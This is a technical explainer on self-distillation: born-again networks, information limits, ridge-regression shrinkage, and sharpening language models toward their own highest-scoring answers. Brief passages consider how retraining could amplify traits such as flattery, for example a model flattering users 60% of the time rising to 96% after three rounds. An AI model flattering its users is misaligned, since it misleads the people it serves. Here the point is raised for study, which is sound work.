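# Self-distillation: why training a model on its own outputs can improve it, and what happens to its values

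## The puzzle of learning from one's own outputs

Self-distillation trains a machine-learning model on its own outputs, or on those of another model with the same design that learned from the same data. It is a special case of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Engineers first used distillation for compression, because a small network that imitates a large one often ends up more accurate than the same small network trained directly on the data. In self-distillation, the student is the same size as the teacher and seems to get no new data about the task, yet it often performs better than the teacher. The method began with image classifiers and has since been used on very large language models. *Ring-Zero* (2026), for instance, describes a self-distillation phase in the training of a reasoning model with a trillion parameters.

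### Targets, temperature and truncation

A classifier that sorts photographs assigns a probability to every label, say 90% to cat, 9% to fox and 1% to dog. A student model can train on the answer "cat", which is a hard target, or on all three probabilities, which form a soft target. The student can learn from the 9% on fox that this cat looks a little like a fox, information the label alone doesn't contain. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built their version of distillation around soft targets in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Language models work the same way, with the next token (a word or piece of a word) in place of the label. They draw each token at random according to its probability, so a student trained on their text gets hard targets whose frequencies reflect those probabilities.

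Temperature and truncation both change the draw. Temperature, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. For the cat photograph, T = 2 turns 90%, 9% and 1% into about 70%, 22% and 7%, while T = 0.5 gives about 99.0%, 1.0% and 0.01%. Truncation removes the least likely options before the draw, for example by keeping only the ten most likely tokens (top-k), or the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95% (top-p).

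The student then adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, write the usual one as a weighted sum:

loss = α × (mismatch with the true labels) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the teacher)

The mismatch here is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the student gives to the target. Setting α to 0 removes the true labels.

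### Born-again networks

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) made self-distillation a subject of its own with *Born Again Neural Networks*. They trained an image classifier until it stopped improving, then trained a new network, with the same architecture but a different random starting point, to match the first network's output probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, a DenseNet teacher had an error rate of 18.25% and its student 16.95%. All four sizes of DenseNet improved this way, and all four did better without the true labels (α = 0) than with them.

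Repeating the procedure helped further, up to a point. One DenseNet's error fell from 17.16% to 15.5% over three generations of students, but another got worse between its second and third. On the easier CIFAR-10, with ten classes, three of the eight students were slightly worse than their teachers, although the paper describes the errors as systematically lower or equal. The language models in the study improved only when the true next words stayed in the loss. Furlanello and colleagues suggest this is because their image teachers had already fitted the training labels almost perfectly, while their language teachers were far from doing so.

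The soft targets carry information about which classes resemble each other, such as cats and foxes, but this can explain only part of the improvement. When the team shuffled the probabilities of all the classes except the top one, which destroys that information, the teacher with 18.25% error still produced a student with 17.84% error.

### An upper limit on information

There is a theorem that seems to forbid all this. The mutual information between two things, written I(X; Z), measures how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Let X be the truth about some task, Z the teacher, and Z′ a student that sees only text the teacher wrote. The data processing inequality states that

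I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z)

In words, the student cannot hold more information about the task than the teacher did. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to self-training with a short proof. One can split the information that teacher and student jointly hold about X in two ways: as I(X; Z) plus whatever the student adds to the teacher, or as I(X; Z′) plus whatever the teacher adds to the student. The student adds nothing to the teacher, because it came from the teacher's text and some random numbers that have no connection to the task. The teacher's addition to the student cannot be negative. So I(X; Z) is at least as large as I(X; Z′). Drawing more samples, or more varied ones, does not get around this. (Strictly, the prompts that the teacher answers may carry information too, and then the limit is what teacher and prompts hold between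 them.)

The inequality is true but constrains less than it seems to, because people score models on right answers rather than mutual information. The product of two large primes contains complete information about its factors, but a person who has only the product may still be unable to find them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that extra computation can make existing information more accessible without adding to it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, answer the puzzle similarly, by treating self-improvement as a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one. A student can therefore be more useful than its teacher even if it holds less information.

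### Exact copying changes nothing on average

A piece of elementary calculus leaves less room for escape. Write p(y) for the probability that a model gives to an output y, and ∇ for the gradient, which records how a quantity changes as each parameter changes. A training step on the sample y moves the parameters along ∇ log p(y). If the model drew y from its own probabilities, then the average step, with Σ running over all possible outputs, is

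Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y)

= Σ p(y) · ∇p(y) / p(y) = Σ ∇p(y)

= ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The last line holds because probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and its only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of A. Training on a sampled A raises the parameter by an amount proportional to 0.3, and training on a sampled B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.7. The increases are smaller but more frequent, so the average change is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero.

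*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity and calls naive self-training a fixed point. A student that starts from random parameters, as the born-again networks did, can still learn, but it learns to match the teacher. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that, with unlimited data, training on cross-entropy reproduces the distribution the data came from.

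Any real training run uses a finite number of samples, so each step shifts the model at random, even though the shifts have no preferred direction. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under a concavity condition on the updates, a model that repeatedly trains on its own fresh samples loses expected entropy (the spread of its outputs) with every step. The 70/30 model may drift to 75/25 or 65/35, and if it ever reaches 100/0 it will never sample B again and cannot come back. The prediction of falling expected entropy still applied when the team reversed the sign of the training, so that the model moved away from each of its samples. This narrowing doesn't favor correct answers, because to first order the expected probability of each answer stays the same.

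The identity also requires that the samples come from the model's exact probabilities and that the loss use the full log-probability of each sample. *SPECTRUM* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists these conditions, which ordinary practice breaks. Averaging the loss over the length of a sample, which is common, can prevent the cancellation, and so can the default sampling settings. In the paper's experiment, a small coding model trained for five rounds on everything it wrote, right or wrong, sampled at temperature 0.8 with 95% top-p truncation. Its pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, rose from 37.94% to 41.45%. Over the same rounds, the number of structurally different correct programs in 64 attempts at a task fell from 12.8 to 8.5, and the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 72.0% to 70.4%. This was a single training run, so the exact figures warrant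 some caution. Still, it illustrates how training on unfiltered outputs can improve a model without contradicting the identity, since neither the samples nor the loss met the identity's conditions.

### Departures from copying

If training a model to copy its unaltered samples exactly yields no gain on average, any systematic gain comes from something else in the procedure. The five main candidates are all in common use.

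- An imperfect fit, or a regularizer, meaning a penalty or restriction that keeps the student from fitting its targets exactly. Furlanello and colleagues trained their students with weight decay, which penalises large parameters.
- Altered sampling. Zhang and colleagues had language models write programs, typically at a temperature above 1 and with truncation, and then trained each model on its own unchecked programs. All six of the models they tried got better at coding.
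- Selection among samples. In *Ring-Zero*, the developers keep the shortest correct solution out of several, have the model cut whatever it judges redundant, and train the original base model on the rest.
- Extra context for the teacher. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the teacher is a version of the same model that sees a finished attempt and whether the attempt was right. The student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing either. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) goes further: the model writes the problems as well, along with the worked answers that serve as the extra context.
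- Original labels kept in the mix. *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) starts with the teacher's outputs as targets and shifts gradually to the true labels, so that the student can surpass its teacher.

The correctness check in *Ring-Zero* and the true labels in *BAM!* bring in information from outside the model, but some of these departures, such as a change of temperature, do not. Many practical recipes combine several departures, which makes it hard to tell which one produced the gain.

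Imperfect fit is the strangest item on the list, since it sounds like failure. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out that a self-distilled student can beat its teacher only by failing to match it, because a perfect copy would have the same accuracy. They distilled an image network into another with the same architecture on CIFAR-100, and added artificial images to the training set to give the student more examples of the teacher's outputs. The student then agreed with the teacher more often, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. In a much easier task, they trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits, then used it to teach a student with the same architecture on tens of thousands of digits and up to about 700,000 further characters. The student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images and was no more accurate.

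But a mismatch between student and teacher isn't beneficial in itself. When Stanton and colleagues used a stronger teacher, an average of three networks, closer agreement came with slightly higher accuracy. The students had the capacity to copy their teachers, and the researchers attribute their failure to do so largely to the difficulty of the optimization. This failure allows a student to differ from its teacher, but nothing so far explains why the difference should so often be an improvement.

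### Three explanations, and what they mean for values

The first explanation is that retraining removes noise, because the student learns the regular patterns in the teacher's outputs and loses some of the accidental errors the teacher absorbed from its data. The second is sharpening, which Huang, Block and colleagues formalise. In this account, the model already gives some probability to good answers and scores them above bad ones, and retraining moves probability towards the answers it scores highest. The last is that the training loop also includes an outside signal, such as a test, a proof checker or a person's decision about which samples to keep.

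Which of these explanations is right matters for more than accuracy, because the outputs that carry a model's skill also carry its traits, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, flatters its users or admits doubt. If retraining mainly removes noise, a rare but valuable behaviour could disappear along with the errors. If it mainly sharpens, it should strengthen whatever the model already leans towards, whether flattery or candour. If the gains depend on an outside signal, that signal will shape the traits it measures and leave the others uncorrected. Some proposals for building safe AI systems would repeat distillation many times, alternating it with amplification (making the model temporarily more capable, for example with more thinking time), so even a small change in traits per round could add up.

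## The view that retraining removes noise and adds regularization

The statistical explanation starts with the teacher's predictions, which are usually smoother than the labels it learned from. Suppose a training set contains two almost identical photographs, one labelled "cat" and the other mistakenly labelled "fox". A network that doesn't memorise them separately will give both photographs similar odds, somewhere between the two labels. The student then trains on those odds instead of the mistaken label. Zhang and Sabuncu mention such near-duplicates when explaining why a model should learn from similar examples together rather than from each label alone.

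Retraining then smooths a second time. Whether this helps depends on what the smoothing removes. In ridge regression, one of the simplest statistical models, we can calculate that exactly.

### Shrinkage in ridge regression

Ridge regression predicts an output y from several inputs x by giving each input a coefficient β. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ (y − xβ)² + λ Σ β²

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. The inputs vary a lot along some directions (combinations of inputs) and very little along others. Write d for the strength of a direction, meaning the sum of the squared input values along it, and b̂ for the coefficient that would fit the labels best without a penalty. With a suitable choice of directions, the problem splits into a separate small one for each, which is to minimise d(b − b̂)² + λb². Setting the derivative to zero gives d(b − b̂) +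 λb = 0, so

b = b̂ × d / (d + λ)

The multiplier d/(d + λ), or shrink factor s, is close to 1 in strong directions and close to 0 in weak ones.

A student with the same inputs and λ then fits the teacher's predictions. Those predictions follow the coefficient s·b̂ exactly, so the student shrinks it by s again, to s²·b̂. After k rounds of self-distillation, the coefficient is s^(k+1)·b̂. After five rounds, a direction with a factor of 0.9 still has 53% of b̂, while one with a factor of 0.5 has less than 2%. This tends to help because the random error in b̂ has a variance proportional to 1/d, so the directions that shrink fastest also have the noisiest estimates.

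In this example, two directions have strengths 9 and 1, and λ = 1, so the shrink factors are 0.9 and 0.5. The true coefficients are (1, 0), but label noise makes the unpenalised estimates (1, 0.6). The table gives the sum of the squared errors in the two coefficients. Its last column repeats the calculation for the case where the true coefficients are instead (1, 0.6).

| Model | Coefficients | Error if the truth is (1, 0) | Error if the truth is (1, 0.6) |
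|---|---|---|---|
| First fit (teacher) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| One round of self-distillation | (0.81, 0.15) | 0.059 | 0.239 |
| Two rounds | (0.729, 0.075) | 0.079 | 0.349 |

When the truth is (1, 0), the first round halves the noise in the second coefficient and removes only 0.09 of the first, so the error falls. By the second round, little noise is left to remove, and the further loss of signal outweighs the benefit of removing it. A third round would bring the error to 0.120, worse than the teacher's.

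One round of self-distillation does better here than any single ridge fit. The student's error is 0.059, while the best choice of λ, about 2, gives 0.073. Self-distillation squares the shrink factors, which changes them from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.81 and 0.25. This widens the gap between them, so the student can suppress the noisy direction while losing less of the good one than a single fit with a larger λ would.

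The last column is the main reason for caution. The data, teacher and arithmetic are the same, but self-distillation now more than doubles the error because the weak direction contained real signal. Nothing in the procedure shows which case applies. The gain in the first case depends on the assumption that weak directions contain mostly noise. That assumption is often good, but it comes from outside the data, through someone's choice of ridge penalty.

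### More rounds, more regularization

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) gave the first rigorous analysis of this effect. It covers curves as well as straight lines, and each round of training selects the smoothest function whose average squared error on its training targets stays within a fixed tolerance. Because the tolerance is fixed instead of λ, the strength of the penalty changes between rounds. It tends to grow, since the targets shrink towards zero each time and the same tolerance permits a larger relative error. The shrinkage no longer follows powers of one factor, but the weak components still fade fastest and the fitted function uses fewer and fewer effective building blocks.

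Eventually the targets become so small that a function equal to zero everywhere fits them within the tolerance, and every later student is zero too. In the paper's illustration, which uses eleven noisy points from a sine wave, self-distillation first improved the curve, then flattened it, and the solution collapsed after the fourth fit. If the tolerance were zero, each student would reproduce its teacher, which is the regression version of the rule that exact copying brings no gain.

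Mobahi and colleagues also ran chains of more than ten rounds with two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell as the rounds went on, while test accuracy rose and then declined. This is what one would expect if each round adds regularization. They found a similar pattern with the cross-entropy loss, which their theory doesn't cover.

These students never saw the original labels again. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, analysed what happens when they do. Each student fits a blend with weight α on the original labels and 1 − α on the previous model's predictions. In each direction, a round of training replaces the coefficient b with s × (αb̂ + (1 − α)b). Repeating this forever leads to the value that the step no longer changes, which works out as

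b = b̂ × d / (d + λ/α)

An endless chain of students is equivalent to one ordinary ridge fit with the penalty λ divided by α. In the worked example with α = 0.5, keeping the original labels stops the chain from collapsing to zero, but its error settles at 0.073 and no longer reaches 0.059. Much of the practical evidence comes from recipes that keep the original labels, so we can learn little from it about how far a model could go on its own predictions alone.

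### How much weight to give the teacher

Let ξ = 1 − α be the weight on the teacher's predictions when they are blended with the labels. Then ξ = 1 is pure distillation, with no original labels, and ξ = 0 gives back the teacher. In ordinary practice ξ stays between 0 and 1, but Das and Sanghavi (2023) showed in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* that the best ξ can exceed 1 when the labels are very noisy. This puts a negative weight on the labels, which they call "anti-learning". The student moves away from the labels, past the teacher's predictions, because the difference between the two is mostly noise. In the worked example the best ξ is 1.18, but it improves only slightly on pure distillation (0.058 against 0.059).

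Das and Sanghavi also gave conditions under which the best student beats even a teacher with the best possible λ. The more surprising guarantee concerns teachers whose λ is wrong. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, write R(λ) for the teacher's expected squared error on new data, R′(λ) for its slope as λ changes, and D for the average squared difference between the predictions of the teacher and those of the purely distilled student. They prove that the best weight and the resulting error are

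ξ* = −(λ/2) × R′(λ) / D

best student's error = R(λ) − (λ²/4) × R′(λ)² / D

The student is strictly better than the teacher wherever R′(λ) is not zero, meaning that a slightly different λ would have changed the teacher's error. The proof requires no assumption about the data distribution, and the result also holds when the new data come from a different source than the training data.

This follows from comparing the two models in a single direction, where the teacher's factor is s and the pure student's is s². The difference, s − s², equals dλ/(d + λ)², which is −λ times the derivative of s with respect to λ. So, to first order, adding a little of the pure student is equivalent to raising λ a little, and subtracting a little is equivalent to lowering it. Unless the teacher's error is flat at its current λ, one of these changes must reduce the error. ξ* is therefore positive if more regularization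 would reduce the teacher's error and negative if less would.

Pure distillation can only add regularization, so it does harm when the teacher already has too much. When λ is raised to 9 in the worked example, with the truth at (1, 0), the teacher's coefficients are (0.5, 0.06) and its error is 0.254. Pure distillation shrinks the coefficients again, to (0.25, 0.006), and the error more than doubles to 0.563. The best weight is −1.86, which undoes the excess shrinkage and reduces the error to 0.027. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, with negative weights at large λ and students trained by pure distillation that were worse than their teachers.

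The theorem doesn't guarantee any gain from a well-tuned teacher, because the slope is zero at the best λ. A student of a badly tuned teacher can still beat the best ridge fit, as the worked example shows, but this isn't guaranteed either. Dang and colleagues tested whether it happens on four datasets. The best student beat the best ridge fit for blog comments and air quality, but not for crime statistics or CIFAR-10 images.

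Repeated rounds can improve the fit further if the teacher weight is chosen separately for each round. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, show that with as many rounds as there are directions, r, the weights can set each direction's final multiplier separately, as long as no two directions have the same strength. In the original worked example, two rounds with teacher weights of about −1.32 and 5.89 would make the estimates exactly (1, 0). For a family of problems in which the truth lies entirely along the strongest direction, they prove that r rounds can reduce the avoidable part of the error to at most γ²/n, where γ² is the variance of the label noise and n is the number of examples. A ridge fit cannot reduce it below 0.98rγ²/n, whatever its λ, which is roughly a hundred times as large when there are a hundred directions.

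The proven advantage over a single round of self-distillation is much weaker than this suggests. The lower bound on single-round error is about r/517 times γ²/n, so further rounds are guaranteed an advantage only when there are more than 517 directions. The assumption that the truth lies wholly along the strongest direction is also ideal for a method that shrinks the others. Still, Pareek and colleagues report reductions in squared error of up to 47% on real regression tasks, so the effect isn't confined to hand-picked problems.

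Mobahi and colleagues found that further rounds of self-distillation eventually hurt. Pareek and colleagues found that further rounds never hurt if the weights are well chosen, because a well-chosen weight can always cancel a harmful round. Both are right, but good weights are hard to choose. Choosing −1.32 and 5.89, for example, required knowing that the second coefficient was pure noise.

### Where the weights come from

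In practice, researchers use labels to choose the weights. Pareek and colleagues choose the weights that perform best on validation data. Dang and colleagues have a less demanding method that estimates the best ξ from the training set and its labels, without held-out examples.

*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, removes those labels. The original training data are unavailable, so the student trains only on the teacher's answers to new, unlabelled inputs. The final predictor is a weighted combination of teacher and student. For large ridge problems, the best combination is strictly better than the teacher for almost every pair of penalties. This holds even if the new inputs are unstructured random numbers, which suggests that the inputs contain no hidden information about the task.

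But the team also proves that the best weight cannot be determined from the teacher's answers and the unlabelled inputs alone. Finding it takes a small set of labelled examples. In the worked example, the same teacher and student need a weight of 1.18 if the truth is (1, 0) and −1.76 if it is (1, 0.6), so even the sign of the weight depends on the truth. More unlabelled data doesn't remove the need for labels, and can even make the best combination worse when the penalties are fixed.

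Self-distillation can remove noise with no new data, but it is guaranteed to do so only with either a correct assumption about where the noise is or a few labels to check it. This is probably the most important qualification to the statistical explanation. Very few labels can be enough because they only have to set one number, which requires much less outside information than a test or a human judgement for every sample. It would therefore be misleading to say that the labels taught the student the task.

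### Smoothing and hidden features in image networks

Neural networks have no single λ, so the case for regularization there has to rest on experiments. Zhang and Sabuncu compared self-distillation with label smoothing, a standard regularizer that takes a little probability away from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. They describe self-distillation as instance-specific label smoothing because a teacher gives an ambiguous photograph a softer target than a typical one. In their formulation, both methods express a prior belief about each image's label probabilities. Label smoothing uses the same even prior for every image, and self-distillation approaches label smoothing as the teacher's temperature rises without limit.

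To separate the two effects, they adjusted the teacher's temperature until its targets gave the correct class an average probability of about 85%, the same as in label smoothing. Self-distillation was more accurate than label smoothing in every comparison, across three image datasets and two types of network. So accuracy depends on which images get the softer targets, as well as on how soft the targets are overall. A variant that takes less compute and has no separately trained teacher supports this. It smoothed the labels more for images on which the model was less confident, and it beat ordinary label smoothing in all but one comparison.

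They also trained ten generations of students. Test accuracy rose overall as the teachers' predictions became softer and more varied, but a single generation with a higher temperature did better than the best of the ten. Repeated distillation may therefore be a slow way to get a benefit that a higher temperature can provide in one round. Their chain didn't show the decline that Mobahi and colleagues saw, so the useful number of rounds depends on the details of training.

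*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives a rival account, in which the student gains features instead of losing noise. It starts from the idea that many images can be labelled correctly from any one of several features. A car, for example, is recognisable from its wheels, its headlights or its windows. If 80% of the images in a class show two such features and 20% show only one, a network that learns just one feature classifies the 80% correctly, along with half of the rest. It then memorises the remaining 10% of its training images without learning the other feature, so it scores 100% in training and 90% on new images.

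Which features a network learns depends on its random starting point, so an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, covers more features than any one of them. In self-distillation, the student has to learn the teacher's features to match its soft targets, and it also learns some of its own because it starts from a different point. The student therefore resembles an ensemble of two networks. Strictly speaking, this isn't regularization, but it also explains how a student can improve without new data.

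In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested the ensemble account and the basic claim that students beat their teachers. They reasoned that if each new student adds its own features to the inherited ones, accuracy should keep rising over several rounds. They ran three rounds in each of twelve settings on CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose every time in only two. In a typical case it went from 95.57% to 95.80%, then 95.58%, then 95.62%. This is evidence against a strong version of the ensemble account. It is weaker evidence against a weak version, because a class of images may have only a few useful features and one extra round could be enough to find them.

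Their more serious criticism is that earlier experiments used poorly trained teachers. On CIFAR-10, the teacher of Mobahi and colleagues reached 80.5% accuracy and its student 81.3%. Pham and colleagues used a smaller network with better training settings, and their teacher reached about 95.6% without distillation. A student's gain over a poorly trained teacher may only make up for regularization that the teacher should have had from the start. The ridge regression results are consistent with this, since they guarantee gains only where the teacher's λ is wrong.

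However, the gains persisted when the teachers improved. In eleven of the twelve CIFAR-10 settings, the first student beat its teacher by between 0.06 and 0.30 percentage points. Results from repeated runs typically varied by around 0.1 points, so the smaller gains mean little by themselves, but their consistency suggests a real effect. Accuracy rose more on CIFAR-100, from 76.30% to 77.73%, and from 78.22% to 80.71% with a stronger teacher trained on artificially varied images. Weak baselines therefore inflated the early evidence but don't explain all of it. All of these students also kept the original labels in their loss, so the experiments don't test pure distillation.

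Pham and colleagues prefer to explain the gains through flat minima. A minimum is flat if slightly changing the model's parameters doesn't raise the loss much, and many researchers associate flatness with better performance on new data. In Pham and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the first-round students were flatter than the teachers. But the evidence in their paper is mixed, and flatness may accompany the improvement without causing it. On a dataset of house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher but less flat by both measures. On CIFAR-10 without the artificial variation, a training method that explicitly seeks flat minima gave higher accuracy than self-distillation, even though the self-distilled students were flatter.

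### How much carries over to language models

None of the theorems covers a modern language model. The results on shrinkage and repeated rounds hold for linear regression or for kernel regression, which extends it to curves. The prediction-only results extend to logistic regression, a simple classifier. The link to neural networks depends on a theory that extremely wide networks behave like kernel regression, and Mobahi and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not fit this theory well. Experiments on image classifiers do at least show the predicted rise and fall. The argument for language models rests mostly on an analogy that is weak in several places.

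One difference is that a ridge student starts afresh, with a penalty that pulls every coefficient towards zero, while a language model usually continues from its own parameters and takes a few small steps that keep it near where it began. In the one-direction problem, this corresponds to penalising the distance from the teacher's coefficient, b₀, so the student minimises d(b − b₀)² + λ(b − b₀)². The minimum is at b = b₀, so the coefficient doesn't shrink. Weight decay still pulls the parameters towards zero during such training, but it has little effect in a short run.

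How much noise the teacher has absorbed also matters. The language models that Furlanello and colleagues used as teachers were far from fitting their training data, so they probably had little memorised noise for a student to remove. Something similar is probably true of large models that see most of their training text only a few times. A model that has made many passes over a small set of examples is a better candidate for noise removal.

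The most direct evidence on language models supports a different benefit, faster training. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) argue that distillation speeds up training without changing where it ends. They analyse models with no ridge penalty (λ = 0), where the shrink factor is 1 in every direction, so it makes sense that they find no lasting gain in accuracy. In their setting, distillation removes the randomness of individual labels during training. A teacher's average prediction is a less noisy training signal than a single label, and the advantage grows with the variance of the labels.

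In a test of this theory on GPT-2, an early language model, a small version reached a given loss on held-out text in fewer steps when it learned to match a medium-sized version's probabilities than when it learned from the actual next tokens. The reduction in steps was largest on text with the least predictable tokens, as the theory suggests. But the teacher was larger than the student, so this wasn't self-distillation. The student also learned from the teacher's full probabilities, whereas training on sampled text uses hard targets, which bring back the randomness that soft targets remove.

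When a model is trained on its own outputs, the closest equivalent to ridge shrinkage is probably truncation, which removes unlikely tokens much as repeated ridge fits shrink the weakest directions toward zero. Truncation also relies on a similar assumption, that tokens the model gives low probability are mostly errors. When one of those tokens is correct, the student still learns to avoid it.

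## The view that retraining brings out ability the model already has

Truncation removes unlikely tokens one at a time, and sharpening applies a similar idea to whole answers. A model seldom produces the answers it scores highest, because it samples from an enormous number of possible texts. Retraining makes those high-scoring answers more common. Huang and colleagues based their theory of sharpening on the observation that models are often better at judging answers than at finding good ones.

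Checking an answer can be easier for a model than producing one, just as a Sudoku puzzle takes people much longer to solve than to check. A model can therefore write 50 answers to a question and keep the one it scores highest, but this takes about 50 times as much computation per question. If the model then trains on the answers it kept, it can learn to produce similar ones at the first attempt, without repeating the search for each question.

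### Self-reward and the sharpened model

A self-reward is a score for an answer that comes from the model alone, without a test or a human judgement. The theory uses the simplest one,

r(y | x) = log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the original, or base, model gives to the whole answer y when the prompt is x. This is easy to compute, because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The target of sharpening, y*, is the answer with the highest self-reward, which here means the likeliest answer. The definition doesn't mention correctness, so whether y* is any good is a question for experiments.

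A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y* a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, it gives y* a probability of at least 60% on at least 95% of prompts. Sharpening much further is unnecessary with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. If y* has a probability above 50%, each of its tokens does too, given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding always produces y*.

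Without that majority, greedy decoding can miss the likeliest answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 40% of the time and with B 60% of the time. After A it always writes the same text, while after B it picks one of three equally likely continuations, so each of those full answers has a probability of 20%. The likeliest answer starts with A, but greedy decoding starts with B. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales, reduces the share of A to 31%, whereas squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the four whole answers raises it to 57%. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use a similar example to correct the common belief that a low temperature sharpens whole answers.

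Huang and colleagues prove that finding y* is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Their proof uses a simple model whose early tokens are coin flips. The probability of a later token depends on how well the flips fit together, according to a table of preferences for each pair. It is easy to sample from this model and to compute the probability of any given answer. But finding the likeliest answer requires finding the best combination of flips, and 100 flips have about 10³⁰ combinations. A model can therefore have no quick way to produce the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

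### Two ways to sharpen a model

Huang and colleagues analyse two training methods. The simpler one, which they call SFT-Sharpening (for supervised fine-tuning), has three steps:

1. Sample N answers to each prompt from the base model.
2. Compute the self-reward of every answer and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt (best-of-N selection).
3. Fine-tune the model on the prompts and the answers it kept.

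The selection step distinguishes this from training on unfiltered samples. As N and the number of prompts grow, the student approaches a fully sharpened model.

The other method, RLHF-Sharpening, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Write q(y) for the student's probability of an answer and p(y) for the base model's. Training maximises

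average of log p(y) − β × average of log [q(y) / p(y)]

where both averages run over the student's own answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student has moved from the base model, and β sets the penalty for moving. Collecting the terms gives

−β × average of [log q(y) − (1 + 1/β) log p(y)]

which is largest when q(y) is proportional to p(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, the best student has the base model's probabilities squared and rescaled. A smaller β gives a higher power, and as β approaches zero all the probability moves to y*.

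One version of this method needs only two sampled answers per prompt. It trains the student until the log-odds of the first answer over the second have risen by the difference in their self-rewards divided by β. If the first answer scores 2 points higher and β = 0.5, the log-odds should rise by 4, for example from 2 to 6.

In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) point out that Karan and Du's sampling method targets the same distribution. A developer can therefore sharpen a model during training, or leave it unchanged and sharpen each answer as it is generated, which takes more computation per answer.

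### A 60/40 split

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 69% and 31%. If the updated model provides the scores for another round, the new probabilities are squared and rescaled in the same way. The last column of the table shows the probability that at least one of ten attempts is right when the majority answer is wrong.

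| Round | Split | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong | Right at least once in ten, if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60/40 | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 1 | 69/31 | 69% | 31% | 97% |
| 2 | 84/16 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 3 | 96/4 | 96% | 4% | 32% |

Squaring the original probabilities three times raises them to the eighth power, so one round with β = 1/7 would have the same effect. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the repeated version, in which each updated model supplies the self-reward for the next round.

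Whether sharpening helps on average depends on how often the model's most common answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70% of questions, and the wrong answer 60% of the time on the other 30%, three rounds raise its average accuracy from 54% to about 68%. Accuracy can't exceed 70%, because sharpening moves the model toward its most common answer to each question. The same arithmetic applies to any pair of answers, so a model that flatters its users 60% of the time and corrects them 40% of the time would flatter them 96% of the time after three rounds.

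Tomihari and Sato prove a general version of this. As the power rises, the expected accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and self-reward, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together across the model's answers. The covariance is positive when the 60% answer is right and negative when it is wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to other methods that reward a model for its own confidence, including majority-vote training. It shows that all of these methods sharpen the model's initial distribution, which works when the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it doesn't.

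The example treats each question separately, but in a real network all questions share the same parameters, so training on one can affect the others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse of long self-training runs to this interaction, and finds that models with high initial confidence never collapse.

### Coverage and exploration

Best-of-N selection can only keep an answer that the base model writes, so it depends on coverage, the probability the base model already gives to good answers. If a good answer y* has probability c, N samples all miss it with probability (1 − c)^N. To keep that probability below 5%, N has to be about 3/c, or 300 samples when c is 1%.

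The coverage coefficient C is the average of 1/p(y* | x) over prompts. If y* has a probability of 10% on half the prompts and 1% on the other half, C is 55, and most of that comes from the harder half. Huang and colleagues prove that SFT-Sharpening needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε² times a measure of how many different models the student could become. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that draws the same number of samples for every prompt can do much better.

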